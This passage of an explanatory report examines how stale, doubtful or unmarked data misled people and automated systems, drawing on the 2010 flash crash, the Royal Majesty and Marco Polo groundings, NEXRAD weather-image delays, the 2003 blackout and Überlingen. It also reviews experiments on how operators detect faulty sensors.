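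A simpler rule, marking any price that has not changed for a minute, would flag the wrong prices. A rarely traded share may go an hour without an update over a healthy connection, and its last price is still current. A busy share's price may be badly wrong ten seconds after its feed breaks. Likewise, a lack of updates from the OPC UA device that reports only changes shows that the value is unchanged only while the link works.

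Even a recent price may be *indicative*, meaning that it is a dealer's estimate of where she would trade. A *firm* price obliges her to trade at it, up to a stated quantity. FIX, a widely used standard for trading messages, has a field that distinguishes indicative quotes from tradeable ones. For US shares, Rule 602 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally requires dealers to honour the quotes they publish. If an exchange can no longer collect and publish quotes that reflect the state of its market, it must notify others, and dealers are then free of the obligation. This notice marks all the affected quotes as doubtful at once.

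### When trading programs stopped

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the trigger of this "flash crash" to a trader who was hedging a portfolio by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sent orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

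This receiving system used almost no information beyond trading volume. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, its sales target for the next minute was 1,800. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth and volume doubled, the target rose to 3,600. The volume figure could be fresh and accurate throughout, so a quality mark would not have helped. The mistake was to treat high volume as a sign of plenty of willing buyers.

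Other programs did check the data they received. Market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, build in pauses that take effect when prices move beyond preset limits. The CFTC and SEC found that many of these systems paused that afternoon, leaving staff to decide whether to resume. Staff considered whether the price moves were real or came from bad data, along with their losses, their position limits and the chance that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards.

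ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) relays the finding that, for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds or more behind. A firm that received both the public feed and the exchange's private feeds could see them disagree. The delay was hard to detect from the public quotes alone because the public feed's central processor put its own timestamp on each quote, so one that had waited 20 seconds at the exchange looked new.

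The pauses made sense for each firm but hurt the rest of the market. Some market makers quoted worse prices, others offered to trade fewer shares, and many withdrew. Sell orders kept arriving and were matched with the remaining offers to buy, including some at a cent a share that market makers had posted only because they were required to quote. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms, later cancelled them.

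When a pump controller stops because of a bad level reading, the tank stops filling, but a market continues when one market maker stops. The remaining programs then receive worse prices, which may lead more of them to stop. An exchange can avoid this by stopping everyone together. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange's software halted all trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price began to recover shortly after trading resumed. We can't tell from one recovery how much the halt contributed, but regulators adopted the same idea for shares. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the temporary measures after the crash included circuit breakers that pause trading in a security, and in options linked to it, when its price moves too far.

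The market makers' programs show that receiving systems can respond to doubtful data, even when it is unmarked, if somebody has written a rule for it. They are weaker evidence of how well such rules identify bad data. Most of the alarming prices were real, in that trades had taken place at them, and the staffs did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a firm stopped trading because it distrusted a feed or because it feared a loss.

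Exchanges require a "delayed" label, but neither the rules nor the crash findings show how often traders miss or misread such marks, so the trading precedent rests on practice rather than measured error rates. Economists who study stale quotes usually mean offers that dealers have not yet updated after news, and they measure who profits from them. To find out whether a hurried trader notices "delayed 15 minutes", researchers would need to compare the orders that traders place with and without the label.

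## Accidents in which a mark was missed, misread or absent

Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a display showed, who looked at it and what they did next. Their reports describe marks that nobody noticed, marks that did not mean what they appeared to mean, and doubtful values that had no mark. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 is especially useful because the ship's GPS receiver marked its positions as unreliable both on a screen for the officers and in the data for the autopilot, but neither the officers nor the autopilot responded.

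### Thirty-three hours with "DR" on the screen

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. A GPS receiver calculated her position from satellite signals, and the autopilot used that position to keep her on a programmed track. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997), reconstructs the voyage from the ship's logs and the officers' testimony.

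About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the receiver's antenna came apart at its connection. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise lines' association reports that the cable ran in the open where people could trip over it, and that someone had painted it at least twice, but the investigators could not establish what had broken the connection. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which starts from the last known position and keeps adding the distance and direction travelled, as measured by the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. The calculated position is a derived value, much like the coasting track on a controller's screen, and it ignores the sideways push of wind and current.

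The receiver signalled the change in four ways.

| What the receiver did | Who or what could respond | Why nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chirped like a wristwatch alarm, for one second in total | An officer within earshot | It stood in the chart room, behind the officers' console |
| Kept the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its own small screen | An officer reading that screen | The officers testified that they did not see the letters |
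| Closed a switch meant for an external alarm | An officer who heard that alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm |
| Changed the status of its data from valid to invalid | The autopilot | Its maker had not programmed it to check the status |

An east-north-easterly wind and sea pushed the ship off her track. She ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the next day, 17 nautical miles from where her officers thought she was. She had drifted at about half a knot on average, or 16 metres a minute. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

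The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them before. NTSB attributed much of the failure to the layout of the bridge, which probably kept the officers from hearing the chirp or noticing the letters when they first appeared. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter from two months after the accident, describes the receiver as being behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console.

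Distance is a weaker explanation for what happened over the following day. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour from GPS data. They also kept an hourly speed record from 15:00 on 9 June to 22:00 on 10 June, with room for 32 entries. If they read the positions off the receiver's own screen, "SOL" was in front of them dozens of times, on a display 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. They needed the latitude and longitude, which looked normal, and may have read nothing else. "SOL" was also a poor choice of letters, because it stood for "solution" but meant that the receiver had no valid satellite solution.

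The NTSB doubted that the officers understood the equipment as well as they said. It concluded that none, except perhaps the navigator, was fully proficient with it, and cited their lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. An officer can know that "DR" stands for dead reckoning without knowing that the receiver will keep producing plausible positions for a day and a half without a satellite signal.

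The same crew had responded to these letters before. When tall buildings or the ship's own structure blocked the antenna, the calculated position jumped about and the map on the radar screen jumped with it. The chirp sounded, the letters appeared and, according to the master, the autopilot's loud alarm usually went off too. The officers had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to a fixed course before acknowledging the alarm, and the signal generally came back within a few minutes. On the voyage to Boston the same letters appeared, but the map moved smoothly and no loud alarm sounded. This suggests that on earlier voyages the officers had been responding to the jumping map and the alarm more than to the letters. However, the officers may also have stopped expecting these episodes, because the company had moved the antenna in February 1995 to prevent them.

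### Evidence that lost to the map

The map at the console showed the ship on course, and the officers interpreted what they saw outside to fit it. On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. An object appeared on his radar at the expected time, bearing and distance, and he took it for the buoy, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a different buoy, which marks a shoal and lies about 15 miles from the one he expected. It thinks the match was a coincidence.

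The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing further. He had set his radar to a range of 6 miles, and a range of 12 miles would have shown the island. The officers normally set the shallow-water alarm to 3 metres, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

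For almost the whole voyage, an automatic logger against the rear wall of the bridge printed figures that conflicted with the map. It took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. From 12:52 on the first day, it printed a course of either 197 or 0 degrees and a speed of 12.7 knots, except for a brief return to normal figures at 13:09. The ship was heading about 336 degrees and, by the officers' records, averaged about 19 knots over the first day. The logger's entries later helped the investigators date the failure, but during the voyage the officers were navigating by the map and the chart.

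### What each maker assumed about the other's machine

The autopilot was part of NACOS 25, a navigation system from the German company STN Atlas, and the receiver came from the American company Raytheon. The two exchanged data under NMEA 0183, a standard of the US National Marine Electronics Association. A message carries a code for the type of device that sent it, such as "GP" for a GPS receiver or "II" for an instrument that combines several sources.

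Raytheon's designers had built a GPS receiver that could also work by dead reckoning, but the standard's list of operating modes covered only GPS and four other navigation systems. They decided to send the label GP in both modes and mark the data invalid during dead reckoning. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the association, they assumed that any device using the positions would recognise the invalid status.

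The label GP identified the device that sent a position, but STN Atlas's designers took it to mean that the position came from satellites. They expected a failed receiver to leave the position blank, stop transmitting, send a special status message or repeat the same position, so they did not program the autopilot to check the status. Raytheon's dead-reckoned positions arrived on time, filled the right fields and changed as the ship moved, and therefore passed all of STN Atlas's tests.

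Both companies had some reason for their choices. Most message types in that version of the standard had no status field, and senders usually reported a missing position by leaving it blank. STN Atlas also said that during the ship's construction it had heard about a Loran-C backup but not about the switch to dead reckoning. But NTSB faulted both designs. It said Raytheon should have programmed the receiver to identify itself as a combined instrument, and STN Atlas, which claimed compatibility with the standard, should have programmed the autopilot to read the status. It also asked the association to add an explicit code for dead reckoning.

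The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than a set distance, which was 200 metres on this voyage. A comparison with the ship's true position would have set off the alarm after about 13 minutes of average drift. But the receiver was now using the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot, so the two positions were virtually identical, according to NTSB. The autopilot also restarted its estimate from each position it accepted. This can hide a slow drift even when the inputs differ, as with the tank program that restarts its prediction every minute.

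The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated its position independently from land-based radio signals. The autopilot could use only one position source at a time, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to STN Atlas concluded that automatically comparing the two sources, with an alarm if they disagreed, might have prevented the accident. The alarm would have needed a limit wider than 200 metres, because the officers expected the two positions to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. At the average rate of drift, an alarm with a two-mile limit would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

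After the accident, the company fitted a receiver from another maker, which blanks the position when it loses the satellite signal. The NTSB expected the blank to trigger the autopilot's alarm immediately, without any change to the autopilot's software. Blanking works even with a program that cannot read marks, because the program has no value to use.

### The Marco Polo, where the alarms sounded

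According to the NTSB, the Royal Majesty's officers would have learned of the fault soon after leaving port if the receiver's alarm had kept sounding until somebody silenced it. Alarms sounded repeatedly on the ferry Marco Polo before she ran aground in October 2023, on a voyage from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in Sweden with 75 people on board. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) found that at 02:00 a date fault in one of her GPS receivers set its clock back to March 2004. The radars and the electronic chart rejected the receiver's positions and sounded alarms, which recurred for about ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them all and took no further action.

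The marks remained on the screens after the alarms stopped. The electronic chart had switched to dead reckoning. Its sidebar showed "Auto Manual DR" instead of the name of the GPS source, and the figures that depended on GPS were highlighted in yellow. One radar also switched to dead reckoning. Its position digits turned from white to red, with the words "Dead Reckoned" underneath. The other radar left its position box blank.

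The crew noticed the blank box, but the investigators describe no such reaction to the red digits. The lookout told the officer on watch that this radar had no position, someone restarted it four times, and the chief officer remarked on it during the first grounding. But the officer on watch saw nothing wrong on the displays he was using and concluded that the problem was limited to that radar. In NRC's terms, the crew detected a problem but failed to assess it.

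The alarms had sounded while one officer was handing over to another. The outgoing officer knew the receiver had lost its signal. He had seen similar faults before, assumed that his colleague also understood the cause, and left the bridge a few minutes later. The colleague was sailing this route for the first time and had learned to use this model of electronic chart on board with a three-page checklist.

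The dead-reckoned position was also misleading because it showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard when she was drifting two to three degrees to port. The software included the effect of earlier currents, which may explain the error. The ship moved gradually west of her route and struck a shoal at 05:13. She shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9.

The master came to the bridge and checked the electronic chart, which showed the ship on her planned route. He continued towards the harbour, and eleven minutes later she was hard aground. Because the chart now showed her drifting slowly in 30 metres of water, he concluded that she had lost propulsion. An hour after that he called the Swedish rescue centre. An operator there could see the ship's true track because her second GPS receiver, which had worked all night, supplied the transmitter that broadcasts a ship's position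 to others. The operator suggested she was on a shoal, and the master answered that his chart showed deep water. He realised the chart was wrong only after the centre called back at 06:49 and asked him to check the position on a paper chart. Between 49 and 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked into the sea.

The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025), a condensed account for seafarers, advises anyone who sees a dead-reckoning notice to check the ship's position immediately, and suggests measuring two distances with the radar. This advice is more useful than a general warning to be alert because it tells the reader what to do when the mark appears, as air traffic rules do for "ISR" and "TRK".

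The Marco Polo accident is weak evidence against persistent alarms as such. A loud alarm an hour out of Bermuda, with no watch change, might well have led the Royal Majesty's officers to the loose cable. The Marco Polo accident does show that a crew can silence an alarm without finding out what caused it, so a log of acknowledged alarms is poor evidence that anyone understood them.

Screens that share a source can also make a wrong value look confirmed. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that in May 2022 one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began to give wrong positions. These appeared on all of the ship's navigation equipment, including the electronic chart and the radars, so an officer who compared the two would have found that they agreed. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

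### One minute on the display, almost eight in the sky

Pilots in the United States can receive weather pictures from NEXRAD, a national network of ground radars. A service provider combines scans from many sites into one image, a *mosaic*, and sends it to the cockpit, where the display shows an age beside it. In safety alert SA-017, NTSB (2012) warned that this age can differ considerably from the age of the weather data, because the display counts from when the provider created the mosaic.

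Suppose a radar site finishes a scan at 14:02 and the provider creates a mosaic at 14:07. At 14:08 the display shows an age of one minute, but the data from that site are six minutes old. If the provider creates another mosaic at 14:12 without a newer scan from that site, the displayed age resets to zero while the data are ten minutes old. The weather is therefore always older than the display indicates, by an amount the pilot cannot see.

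The alert, whose text a pilot posting as terrykohler reproduced on an aviation forum, describes two fatal accidents. In one, a helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010 as its pilot tried to return to base. About halfway through the flight he had received a single image, marked as about one minute old, that showed severe weather about 7 miles from the base. The data were actually about five minutes old, and the weather was just crossing the base when the image arrived.

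The bound from the first section, fastest rate of change × age, shows how much the difference mattered. If the storm covered the 7 miles at a steady speed, it was moving at about 1.4 miles a minute, so an image that was really one minute old would have been wrong by about 1.4 miles. That speed is very fast for a storm, so some of the 7 miles may have come from new cells developing ahead of it.

In December 2011 a light aircraft broke up in flight near Bryan, Texas, after its pilot had diverted to avoid bad weather. The last three weather images he received should each have shown an age of one minute, but their data were about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. Comparing the displayed ages would therefore not have revealed that the data were getting older. According to the images, his path ran along the edge of the rain and should have stayed clear of it, but he flew into a developing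 shower.

According to the alert, the oldest data in a mosaic can, in extreme cases, be 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age, though the NTSB did not believe such cases were typical. A storm moving at 30 miles an hour travels 10 miles in 20 minutes.

Calling these accidents misreadings is a little unfair, because the pilots had every reason to think that "1 min" beside a weather picture meant the weather was one minute old. Pilots' guides warned in general terms that the images arrive late, but the investigators found none that explained how far the displayed age could differ from the real one. More attention to the display would not have helped, and a pilot who checked the age carefully could have been more confident in an old picture than one who ignored it. Researchers have since run an experiment on how best to print the time on such images.

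Neither accident proves that the displayed age misled the pilots. Investigators worked out what the displays received, or probably received, but could not ask the pilots whether they had looked at the age.

### When nothing marked the failure

The Royal Majesty's receiver and the radar mosaics carried some mark, but in other cases a display or a warning system stopped working and looked the same as before.

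Lorenzo (1990), in *A Manager's Guide to Reducing Human Errors*, written for the chemical industry, describes a plant whose control computer became overloaded and stopped updating the operators' screens. The operators adjusted valves, saw no response, and adjusted them further until the valves reached their limits.

Each adjustment would have been reasonable if the screen had been live. An operator who wants to lower a tank from 62% might open the drain valve a little. If the screen still shows 62% a minute later, she opens it further, and then all the way, while the real level falls faster and faster. Unlike most of the stale readings in earlier sections, this one is feedback on the operator's own actions, so each correction increases the error. A running clock of the kind NRC suggests would have given her a chance to notice that the screen had frozen, provided that the clock ran on the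 overloaded computer and stopped when the display did.

Lorenzo's case is an illustration in a manual and, unlike the ship accidents, has no investigation with logs and interviews behind it. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is much better documented, in the final report that the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published in April 2004. The trouble started in Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy relied on software that sounded an alarm and displayed a message whenever important equipment moved outside its normal limits. Shortly after 14:14 this software stopped working. Nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had stopped, so the absence of alarms made it look as if the equipment was within its limits.

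Between 15:05 and 15:42 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off, and each loss increased the load on the remaining lines. The operators received no alarms about these losses. They could still have called up individual readings from the network, but had no particular reason to look for a problem. The two computers that hosted the alarm software had also failed, at 14:41 and 14:54, so screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds at times took as long as 59 seconds.

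At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. The company's computer support staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted one at 15:08. Their checks showed the system running normally, but alarms were still not coming through, and the staff did not ask the operators about them. The operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped until about 15:42, nearly an hour and a half after the failure. Shortly after 16:05 the loss of another major line started a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people.

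The alarm failure was one cause among several. The task force also blamed the company for letting trees grow too close to its lines and for not understanding how vulnerable its system was. It found that the regional coordinator's analysis software was not working properly for much of the afternoon. This is still the clearest case of an unmarked failure, because the operators relied on the absence of alarms for so long and investigators could date when that began and ended. The requirement that grid companies separately monitor their alarm software addresses this fault.

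On the night of 1 July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to the 2004 report by the German accident investigation bureau, BFU, technicians had put the radar system at the Zurich control centre into a reduced mode for maintenance. In that mode the radar screen did not show its usual visual warning of aircraft on conflicting paths, and the controller did not know this. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

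The controller, who was alone and handling traffic at two workstations, noticed the conflict himself 43 seconds before the collision and told the passenger jet to descend. The passenger jet's collision-avoidance equipment was instructing its crew to climb, while the cargo jet's equipment was instructing its crew to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the conflict earlier on his own system and repeatedly tried to telephone Zurich, but he could not get through because technicians were also working on the telephone lines.

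Because so much else failed, nobody can say with confidence that a working visual warning would have prevented the collision, although it would have appeared well before the controller's instruction. The positions on the screen were adequate, but the function that checked them had degraded, and no mark on the controller's screen showed that it was off. As with the alarm software in Ohio, the absence of a warning therefore looked the same as normal conditions.

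### How far accident reports can be trusted as evidence

A single well-documented accident can show that a failure is possible. The grounding of the Royal Majesty showed that an autopilot can receive data marked as invalid and steer by them for 33 hours. Detailed reports can also reveal the order of events, including steps an experimenter might not think to include, such as an alarm during a change of watch.

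Accident reports don't show how often marks fail. Suppose that crews ignore a dead-reckoning mark ten times in a year and one of the ten ships runs aground. The accident report would be the same whether crews had seen a thousand marks and acted on 99% of them, or had seen twenty and acted on half. The company that diagnosed the Marco Polo's receiver reported that several other ships with the same model and software had the same problem. If their crews read the alarms correctly and switched to a working receiver, an accident authority would have had nothing to investigate.

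Accident counts do not give a failure rate. Aviation Week's *Crosscheck Digital Displays NEXRAD Latency* reports 13 accidents in the NTSB's database in which the analysis mentioned NEXRAD, eight of them losses of control in flight. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many flights used the images near storms and how many pilots turned back because of them. Reported accidents are also a biased sample of the failures. An officer who overlooks the letters "DR" in mid-Atlantic usually reaches the coast a few miles off, corrects the course and does not report the mistake.

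Investigators also depend on what survivors remember and choose to tell. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the day of the grounding and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the GPS position was already about 14 miles off at 17:00, and Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding. Either Loran-C was wrong that afternoon and right that night, or his account is mistaken. The officers' statement that they never saw "SOL" and "DR" comes from the same hearing. An officer who had seen the letters and thought them unimportant would have had a reason not to say so, and the report would then describe a misjudged mark as a missed one. Complete records can leave such questions open too. The trading data from the flash crash could not show why a given firm had stopped trading.

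Statements about what would have prevented an accident are the least certain part of these reports. The NTSB's belief that a continuous alarm would have alerted the officers is plausible, but it rests on judgement. Testing it would require putting many crews in the same situation, giving only some of them the alarm, and comparing how many in each group notice the fault.

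## Experiments with faulty readings that carried no mark

In an experiment, researchers know when a reading went wrong, so they can count how many people noticed. Accident investigators usually can't do this. The count for unmarked faults is the baseline for judging how much a mark helps. Suppose 70% of operators respond correctly to a marked fault. The mark has helped a great deal if only 20% would have found the fault without it, but very little if 65% would have.

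Little research is available to set this baseline. In the December 2025 report that the first section drew on, the NRC found few studies of how degraded instruments affect operators, and most of the detailed evidence it describes concerns faulty sensors. Participants in those studies had to find the fault from the readings themselves.

### Telling a bad sensor from a bad plant

In an experiment that NRC describes, Reising and Sanderson asked 44 college students to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Half used a conventional schematic of the equipment and its readings. The other half used an *ecological* display, which draws the relations between quantities as shapes so that the user can see whether the quantities are consistent. Half the students with each display had a full set of sensors, and the rest had a minimal set, with software calculating the values that no sensor measured, which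 made four groups of 11. On some trials part of the process failed and on others a sensor failed, and the students had to diagnose the fault.

The students with the ecological display and all the sensors did best. The other three groups gave the correct diagnosis less than half the time. Those with the ecological display and few sensors did worst, but the difference between them and the students with the schematic display and equally few sensors was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the ecological display's advantage depended on the additional sensors, but not that it is the worse choice when sensors are scarce. The percentages cover plant failures as well as sensor failures, so they are not the rate at which people catch bad readings.

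Reising and Sanderson explained the result with a reservoir like the tank in the first section, where a drifting level gauge also distorts any inflow that software calculates from it. The ecological display shows each flow as a bar and joins the tops of the two bars with a line that tilts when inflow exceeds outflow. If the inflow is calculated, the line tilts as the gauge drifts, but if a sensor on the inlet measures it, the line stays flat while the displayed level climbs.

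A short calculation shows why attention does not help an operator who has only the calculated inflow. Liquid does not appear from nowhere, so for a sound set of readings this quantity should be close to zero:

mismatch = rate at which the level rises − (inflow − outflow)

With three sensors, a gauge that drifts up by half a point a minute produces a mismatch of the same size. With two, the software calculates the inflow by adding the rate of rise to the outflow, so the mismatch is zero whatever the sensors read. A stuck gauge therefore produces no mismatch either. If the true inflow rises from two points a minute to three while the gauge is stuck, the calculated inflow stays at two and the screen shows a steady tank.

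For a larger plant, the number of available checks is usually:

checks = sensors + equations − quantities

One equation relates the tank's inflow, outflow and rate of rise, so the readings can be checked against each other only if all three are measured. Displaying an inflow calculated from the other two readings adds a third number to the screen but doesn't provide a check.

Comparing the level gauge with the two flow meters can reveal a contradiction without identifying its cause. If the tank leaks half a point a minute, the level falls while the flow meters agree. A gauge that drifts down at the same rate gives the same three readings. So even with a full set of sensors, students can confuse a sensor failure with a process failure without being careless. A second level gauge would settle this case. If it holds steady, the first gauge is drifting, and if it falls too, the tank is probably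 leaking.

Professional operators might do worse than students on the reservoir with few sensors, because their training teaches them to trust their instruments. An earlier NRC report on information displays says that when a new symptom fits what operators expect, they become more confident in their understanding of the plant. An operator who believes a delivery is under way would take the rising level and the calculated inflow as two confirmations, although both come from the same gauge.

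People can also run a plant well without finding the fault. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, compared an ecological display with a conventional one for a simulated pasteurisation plant and found no sign that sensor failures harmed steady-state control with either. When software derived the displayed relations from distant measurements, the ecological display still helped people to detect that something was wrong and reason about it, but their diagnoses were less accurate. This is the same gap between detection and situation assessment, and it means good control performance is weak evidence that operators have understood their instruments.

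### One failed sensor out of 35

A sensor fault can also make a display impossible to read. In the early 1990s, Moray and colleagues tested, for NRC, a display of the Rankine cycle, the loop in which a power station boils water, drives a turbine with the steam, condenses the steam and pumps the water back. The display joined the values from 35 sensors into a curve whose shape represented the state of the plant. Other participants used rows of ordinary gauges, in some cases with an added graph of pressure against temperature.

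Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine scenarios recorded from a simplified reactor model. In one, the steam generator pressure reading failed to zero. In another, the steam generator level reading drifted from normal to zero. Overall, the curve improved detection and diagnosis in every group. *Evaluation of a Rankine-Cycle Display for Nuclear-Power-Plant Monitoring and Diagnosis* (Vicente et al., 1996), from the same project, reports that licensed operators outperformed both student groups.

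A single failed sensor bent the curve into a shape that Moray and colleagues called "physically meaningless", even though the plant was normal. An operator using the curve had in effect lost most of the 35 readings, whereas one using ordinary gauges would have lost only one.

The researchers did not analyse the sensor-failure scenarios separately, so they cannot say how many more mistakes people made with the distorted curve. But their point is mainly about geometry and does not need a large sample. Anyone can check it by replacing one pressure with zero and redrawing the curve.

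A badly distorted curve is hard to overlook, whereas the drifting reservoir gauge leaves the display looking normal. The danger with the curve comes afterwards, when the operator has to decide whether the plant has done something extraordinary or a sensor has failed, without her best overview of the plant. Leaving a gap in the curve at the failed sensor would preserve the rest of the picture, but the software would first have to identify that sensor.

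### Readings that scatter

Even a working sensor's readings vary slightly around the true value. St-Cyr and Vicente studied the effect of this *noise* with DURESS II, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two reservoirs. Participants used valves, pumps and heaters to bring each reservoir to a set temperature while keeping enough water in it, since heating a nearly empty one could damage the equipment. Some saw only a diagram of the equipment, while others also saw graphics that showed how the system was functioning, such as the tilting line.

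In their 2004 experiment with 20 engineering students, the researchers based a realistic amount of noise on manufacturers' accuracy figures and varied it at random from trial to trial. As noise increased, both groups took longer to reach a steady state and overshot their targets more often. The students with the graphics also changed their control methods more than the others did, which the researchers attributed to the graphics becoming less useful.

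The tank shows one way in which this can happen. When software calculates a flow from two successive level readings, it magnifies their errors:

typical error in the rate = √2 × typical error in the level ÷ time between readings

If each level reading is typically off by half a point, a rate calculated from readings a minute apart is typically off by 0.7 points a minute. With readings ten seconds apart, the error is 4.2 points a minute, twice the real flow, and the line between the bars swings widely while the level barely moves. Taking readings ten minutes apart reduces the error to 0.07, but the result is then partly stale, because it describes the average flow over the last ten minutes.

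A 2005 experiment, again with 20 students, ran for 110 trials. The first 60 had ordinary noise, and the rest came in blocks of ten with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 times as much. Completion times increased, more so for students with the graphics. Among those with only the diagram, control became less stable at first but returned to its original stability at the two highest noise levels. The researchers suspected that these students had changed their strategy but had not collected the data to confirm it. Practice is another possible explanation. Because the noise always rose in the same order, students were most experienced when it was highest, so the experiment may understate how much noise harms performance.

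Both experiments applied noise to every sensor at once, which is unlikely to happen in a real plant. In 2006 St-Cyr tested another 20 students and increased the noise only on selected sensors. Students using the diagram were unaffected, while those using the graphics became slower and less stable.

From these results NRC concludes that degraded sensors affect users of graphical displays more strongly. Those users can still perform better, as *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013) found. The study gradually raised the noise on selected sensors in a later version of the simulation, and participants with the ecological display reached their targets faster at every noise level and kept the plant steadier. Both findings can hold because a group can lose more time to noise and still be faster. For example, noise might slow one group from six minutes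 to nine and the other from ten to eleven. NRC cites considerable evidence that graphical displays help operators, especially in unplanned events, and does not advise against them. It wants designers to limit how much bad sensors degrade them.

Unlike most of the faults in earlier sections, noise is visible because the numbers jump about. A frozen value stays still, and an operator who is used to seeing the last digit flicker may notice the change, but only if the display shows enough digits. Rounding to whole percentages, as on the tank's screen, would hide the flicker.

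### Two professional crews at Halden

Experiments on students don't show what trained people do in a real control room. The study that came closest to answering this was published in 2019 by Kaarstad, Nystad and colleagues for the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. Two nuclear plant crews each worked through five scenarios in a reactor simulator, and the researchers rated their performance, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them afterwards. The instruments worked in one scenario. In the other four, some indications were missing or wrong, to a medium degree in two scenarios and a high degree in two. The faults occurred during accidents such as a burst steam generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the water that makes steam for the turbine.

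The crews detected the faulty indications in most scenarios but not all. Detection typically began when the whole crew became aware of a suspect reading and then tested it against other indicators. Sometimes a crew did something, such as opening a valve, that should have changed a reading in a known way, but the reading did not change. When crews missed a fault, they were concentrating either on the details of a procedure or on parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed indicators.

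Missing a fault that has no bearing on the current task may do no harm at first, but the crews that had not detected the degradation later had difficulty forming an overview of the accident. Crews that did detect it needed extra time to work out what was wrong. The failures typically caused confusion at the start and made the scenarios take longer to manage. They also led crews to use incorrect procedures, which is more serious because a nuclear crew's response to an accident depends on choosing the right procedure.

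The crews reported trusting the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. This is reasonable, since crews can see which reading is missing, while a wrong number gives them reason to doubt the others. The result supports using a GPS receiver that blanks its position, as the Royal Majesty's replacement did. But the ratings measured trust in the displays, so the study does not establish whether one wrong reading made crews doubt correct ones, which they would then have to spend time checking.

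With only two crews, the researchers analysed the results qualitatively and gave no detection rate. The two crews had eight chances in total to find a fault, four each. If they had found six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 35% to 97%, and even that assumes the eight cases are independent, which they are not. Each crew also met bad indications in four of its five scenarios. By the end it had far more reason to suspect its instruments than a crew on an ordinary shift, so the study may overstate how readily operators detect such faults.

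The student experiments probably err in the other direction on skill. The students had little training, and the simulated plants had few sensors and simple displays. Professionals know which readings should move together and have many more to compare, but they also have more to watch, and years of reliable readings make them trusting. No experiment in the review gives a baseline for a professional crew in its own control room. The method of detection carries over better, because both students and crews needed something to compare the bad reading with.

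### What counts as a second reading

Comparing two readings can expose a fault only if the second does not depend on the same sensor as the first. Control room screens rarely make clear whether it does. Three numbers on three panels may come from one transmitter, just as the Royal Majesty's two positions came from one gyrocompass and one speed log. The NRC expects operators to find it harder to distinguish sensed values from derived ones as digital systems combine data at the sensor itself and supply far more data.

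An operator who opens a valve and watches for the effect has an independent check on the display, because she knows what she did without consulting a sensor. But this test can mislead her. In the NRC's example, an operator tries to raise the water level in the pressurizer, sees no change and concludes that a pump or valve has failed, when the water is rising and the level sensor is at fault. A reading that does not respond shows that something between the control and the screen is broken. To find out which part, she needs other evidence, such as a second gauge or the level in the supply tank.

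Designers can look for such ambiguities before a plant runs. Kim and Seong (2008) proposed using a simulator to produce display patterns for the most worrying accidents and for various sensor failures. Where a sensor failure's pattern looks like an accident's, an operator could mistake the failure for the accident, and the designer knows where another sensor would help. The NRC notes that doing this for every display in a modern plant would take considerable effort and suggests concentrating on the actions that matter most for safety.

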